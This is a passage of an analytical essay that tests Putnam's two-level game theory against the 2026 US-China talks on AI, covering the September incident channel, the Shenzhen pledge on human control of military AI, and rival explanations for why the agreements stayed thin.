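In the weeks before Trump flew to Beijing, his administration disagreed about how to treat American labs. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, and some wanted the government to review such models for safety. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible review to the approval process for new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and David Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett later denied that anyone wanted a "giant new bureaucracy". Sacks thought Chinese models were the real problem, because he expected them to have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months whatever American labs did.

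Officials also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should test models. The Commerce Department's testing center announced new agreements with labs, but days later its staff received orders, without explanation, to take down the announcement page.

The summit gave the White House a reason to put off the decision. One industry source told Axios that the administration might wait for the outcome in Beijing before settling its AI policy. At the summit the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed his executive order on voluntary early access to models.

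### The September agreement

In early September Beijing was still disclosing little about the talks. Asked on September 7 about reports of an AI dialogue within weeks, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in contact, as 邵 and 冯 report in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (2026).

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led economic talks in New York. Officials there discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI discussions as part of consultations on the economy and trade.

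Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover and what each side would tell the other.

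Even a promise to send warnings needs support at Level II. Washington can alert Beijing only to incidents it knows about, and a lab will usually find out first. Suppose labs tell the government about 70 of every 100 serious incidents, and the government passes on 90 percent of those. Beijing would then hear about 63. Of the 37 it missed, labs would have concealed 30 from Washington, and Washington would have withheld only 7. Most of the failures would be involuntary defections, but Beijing could not easily tell them from deliberate silence.

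### Whether the November exchange took place

Both governments said that the next exchange would come by or in November. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman gave no date and suggested asking the responsible Chinese authorities, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

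Bessent was more specific in a speech on November 10. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

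Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says more broadly that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". A reader in China could take this as a general principle rather than a new promise about weapons. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the military pledge would work.

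BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement in Shenzhen, but Bessent did not mention one in his interview, so the claim needs better support.

It is still unconfirmed whether the promised exchange took place. On November 24, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri, still described it as set for November. Washington might count the Shenzhen meeting itself as the exchange, since Bessent had linked the two. But the only new result a senior official has described is the military pledge, which does not cover testing commercial models or defining an incident. A late or private session would not mean the dialogue had failed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

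In the same column, Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such rules would require much more of the labs than a warning system does, and the labs' consent would matter more.

### Two versions of one agreement

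The two governments described the September agreement in separate texts. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on September 25, and China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
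| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The State Council's text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both use "AI" throughout. Either Chinese negotiators accepted a term that their government then avoided, or the White House overstated the agreement.

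"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he had used it at the United Nations earlier that month. By putting it in the agreement, he could show Americans that Xi had accepted his vocabulary, without burdening any lab. Beijing could keep the ordinary term and avoid seeming to follow Trump's lead. Neither government has explained its choice, so these motives are guesses, but the wording probably made the agreement easier for each to present at home.

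Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the White House uses it for AI in general. A later administration could return to the narrower meaning, decide that an attack by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident", and fail to give Beijing a warning it expected.

Officials disagreed more seriously about what the dialogue was for. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. Two days after the State Council's announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman offered to continue the dialogue but also called for a global system of AI governance centered on the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Kratsios could hardly have defended that aim to his American audience.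 Because the dialogue obliges neither country to do anything, each government could describe it to its own audience as it preferred.

### What the two-level account predicts

Putnam's account leads to at least three predictions about these talks. A government divided over how tightly to control its labs should sign only thin, non-binding agreements. Negotiators should have more room once leading labs call for pacing. Foreign deadlines should influence domestic decisions. Most of the events have already happened, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the theory than a successful forecast would be.

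The results were thin. Officials disagreed about how far to go, though a vote in Congress was not the obstacle because the September arrangements are political commitments. After the disputes of May, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick differed in November over restrictions on AI chips, although Bessent then played this down. They disagreed mainly about how much to concede. Putnam expects this kind of division to harm an agreement, so the American side fits his prediction. There is too little public evidence of disputes inside the Chinese government to test the prediction there.

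At the Washington summit, China also agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two countries agreed on more favorable tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). As in Schoppa's study of American demands on Japan, the balance of power can't explain why the two governments set figures for coal and tariffs but did not even define an AI incident.

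A two-level explanation would be that American coal producers clearly gain from larger sales, while many people in Washington fear losing from limits on AI. But coal sales are also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI system. Setting a numerical target did not guarantee quick results either, since the tariff cuts were still unfinished in November.

The evidence fits the prediction about labs less well. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and many lab employees had publicly supported pacing. If this support had led to stricter agreements, we would expect some limit on speed, or at least a commitment to negotiate one. The September texts contain neither, and Bessent described no such commitment after Shenzhen. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

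A wider win-set permits an agreement, but a president can still refuse to propose one. To learn whether the labs had widened Washington's win-set, we would need to see how Congress and the companies responded to a proposed speed limit. Neither government has publicly reported proposing one, so this version of the prediction is untestable for now. There is also no public evidence that either side used its domestic divisions to demand better terms, as Schelling's claim would suggest.

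The evidence on deadlines is mixed. In May, the approaching summit may have delayed Trump's executive action, which he took only after returning from Beijing. But only one anonymous source suggested that officials might be waiting, and the infighting alone could have caused the delay. In September, officials announced the dialogue at the end of the state visit, after Beijing had moved from a noncommittal answer to an agreement in two weeks. The deadline probably helped them finish, but it affected diplomacy more clearly than domestic policy. The White House reached its accord with six companies four days after the visit ended, but the timing is not evidence that the visit caused it.

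On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Cautious diplomacy would have suggested waiting until after the meeting. The summit may have affected the timing of the restrictions, but it did not prevent a decision that Beijing was bound to dislike.

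| Prediction | What happened by late November | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A divided government signs only thin agreements | A dialogue, an incident channel and a broad military pledge | Met, though other explanations predict the same |
| Labs' support for pacing leads to stricter agreements | No limit on speed in the published September texts | Unmet |
| Labs' support gives Washington more room | No public proposal that would reveal the limit | Untestable |
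| Foreign deadlines move domestic decisions | An executive order after the May summit, but new chip rules just before Shenzhen | Met in timing in May, with the cause unproven |

### Rival explanations

Rivals often reach thin agreements, so a thin agreement reveals little about its cause. Suppose someone thinks the two-level account and a simple account of rivalry between states are equally likely to be right. If a thin agreement has a 90 percent chance under the first account and an 85 percent chance under the second, seeing one should raise their confidence in the two-level account only from 50 to about 51 percent. The details of the talks are therefore more informative than their modest result.

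#### States seeking advantage

The talks may have produced little because each government wanted to get ahead of the other. Bessent said in November that American labs must keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it wanted to build its own supply. So each country was trying to depend less on the other while they discussed a shared danger.

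Even dialogue can give a state an advantage. Chow reports that former American officials supported the talks because they could give Washington insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. Rivals may also want an incident channel simply to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither motive requires a firm to influence either government.

This account needs fewer assumptions than Putnam's and explains the absence of limits at least as well. It is less useful for explaining why Hassett and Sacks disagreed before the Beijing summit, or why Kratsios had to reassure Americans about a non-binding dialogue, but those details may have had little effect on the outcome. On the evidence so far, rivalry probably better explains why the two countries accepted no limits, while domestic politics helps explain how they presented what they did accept.

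#### The leaders' own beliefs

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that the technology must develop under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition lasted from September to November, even though the heads of several leading labs had by then supported a slower pace. This suggests that Trump's beliefs explain his position better than what firms wanted.

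Trump seems more willing to restrain American labs himself than to let an international agreement do it. His administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and he signed a safety accord with six companies in September. Xi's statements are harder to use as evidence because he gives up little by making them, and a leader who wanted only to slow the Americans could also call for human control.

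In Putnam's account, a leader can block a deal that would pass at home, so these beliefs do not contradict it. But they make the labs less important. If the president would reject any international speed limit, support from every lab would not change the result.

#### Too little expertise in the agencies with authority

Asia Society's analysis of the bureaucracy suggests a more practical obstacle: the Chinese officials who can join the talks lack the expertise or authority to settle AI policy, and responsibility in Washington is also scattered.

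Several details of the 2026 talks fit this explanation. Economic officials negotiated the incident channel, the Chinese foreign ministry referred a question about the first meeting to other authorities, and neither government said who would receive an alert. In Washington, officials were still arguing in May about which department should test models, which made it unlikely that they would quickly agree on what counts as a dangerous incident.

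The evidence is only suggestive, because foreign ministries often decline to announce meetings and a treasury secretary can bring technical experts along. If a lack of expertise is the main obstacle, as Asia Society suggests, the dialogue should produce definitions and procedures soon after the right specialists join it. If those details are still missing then, disagreement over what each country wants is a more likely cause.

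Putnam also counts agencies as domestic players, but he focuses mainly on what players want. An agency that supports an agreement but lacks the staff to carry it out poses a different problem. Negotiators cannot solve it by offering the agency a concession, although they could give it money to hire people.

#### Decisive choices at home

Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, think the decisive choices about AI are domestic. Events in 2026 give this some support. The strongest restriction on an American lab was the export order against Anthropic in June, and the promises of audits and internal controls came from the White House accord. Neither depended on an agreement with Beijing, and both could have happened the same way without the dialogue.

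This view accepts the part of the two-level account that says domestic politics matters in international bargaining, as it clearly did in 2026. It doubts that the talks also changed what was possible at home, which is Putnam's more distinctive claim and what happened before the Bonn summit. The best candidate for such an effect in 2026 is the executive order that may have been held for the Beijing summit, but nobody has shown that the summit changed its content. Carnegie's emphasis seems right for this year.

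That could change if the two governments began to negotiate real limits, which might win over senators who oppose a rule for American labs alone. So far, neither leader has publicly proposed such limits.

### An outcome that would count against the account

A critic could object that analysts can fit the two-level account to any outcome after the fact, so it explains none of them very well. If the talks produce little, an analyst can blame divisions at home. If they produce a strict agreement, the analyst can say that the labs' support widened the win-set. If the president ignores the labs, the analyst can call him a powerful domestic player.

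To answer this, an analyst would have to commit to an assessment before the next serious negotiation. For each country, it would list the veto players (those who could block an agreement), the terms they had said they would accept, and how much support an agreement needed. Because public statements can mislead, the assessment should also draw on votes, lobbying and earlier compliance. The analyst could not add or remove veto players after seeing the result.

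Suppose the analyst finds that the leading labs and most of Congress oppose a verified speed limit, and that the president needs both groups' support to carry it out. The United States and China adopt the limit anyway. The president offers no side payment, nobody on the list changes position because China is bound too, and the labs comply for a year. This outcome would count strongly against the two-level account, because an agreement outside the predicted win-set would have taken effect and lasted.

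If the two-level account gave this outcome a 5 percent chance and an explanation based on the leader's own beliefs gave it 30 percent, someone who had considered the two explanations equally likely should lower their confidence in the two-level account from 50 to about 14 percent. The percentages are invented, but they show how much more we could learn from a surprising agreement than from another vague one. An analyst might reply that they had only overestimated the labs' power. One such mistake could be bad luck, but repeated ones would mean that the account was little help in predicting agreements.

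The incident channel could provide a smaller test sooner. If firms have as much influence as a two-level account of AI implies, the rules for alerts should stay close to what labs are willing to report. If Washington and Beijing required quick reports of minor incidents over the labs' objections, and the labs complied without new legal penalties or other inducements, the account would overstate how much a government needs the labs' consent.
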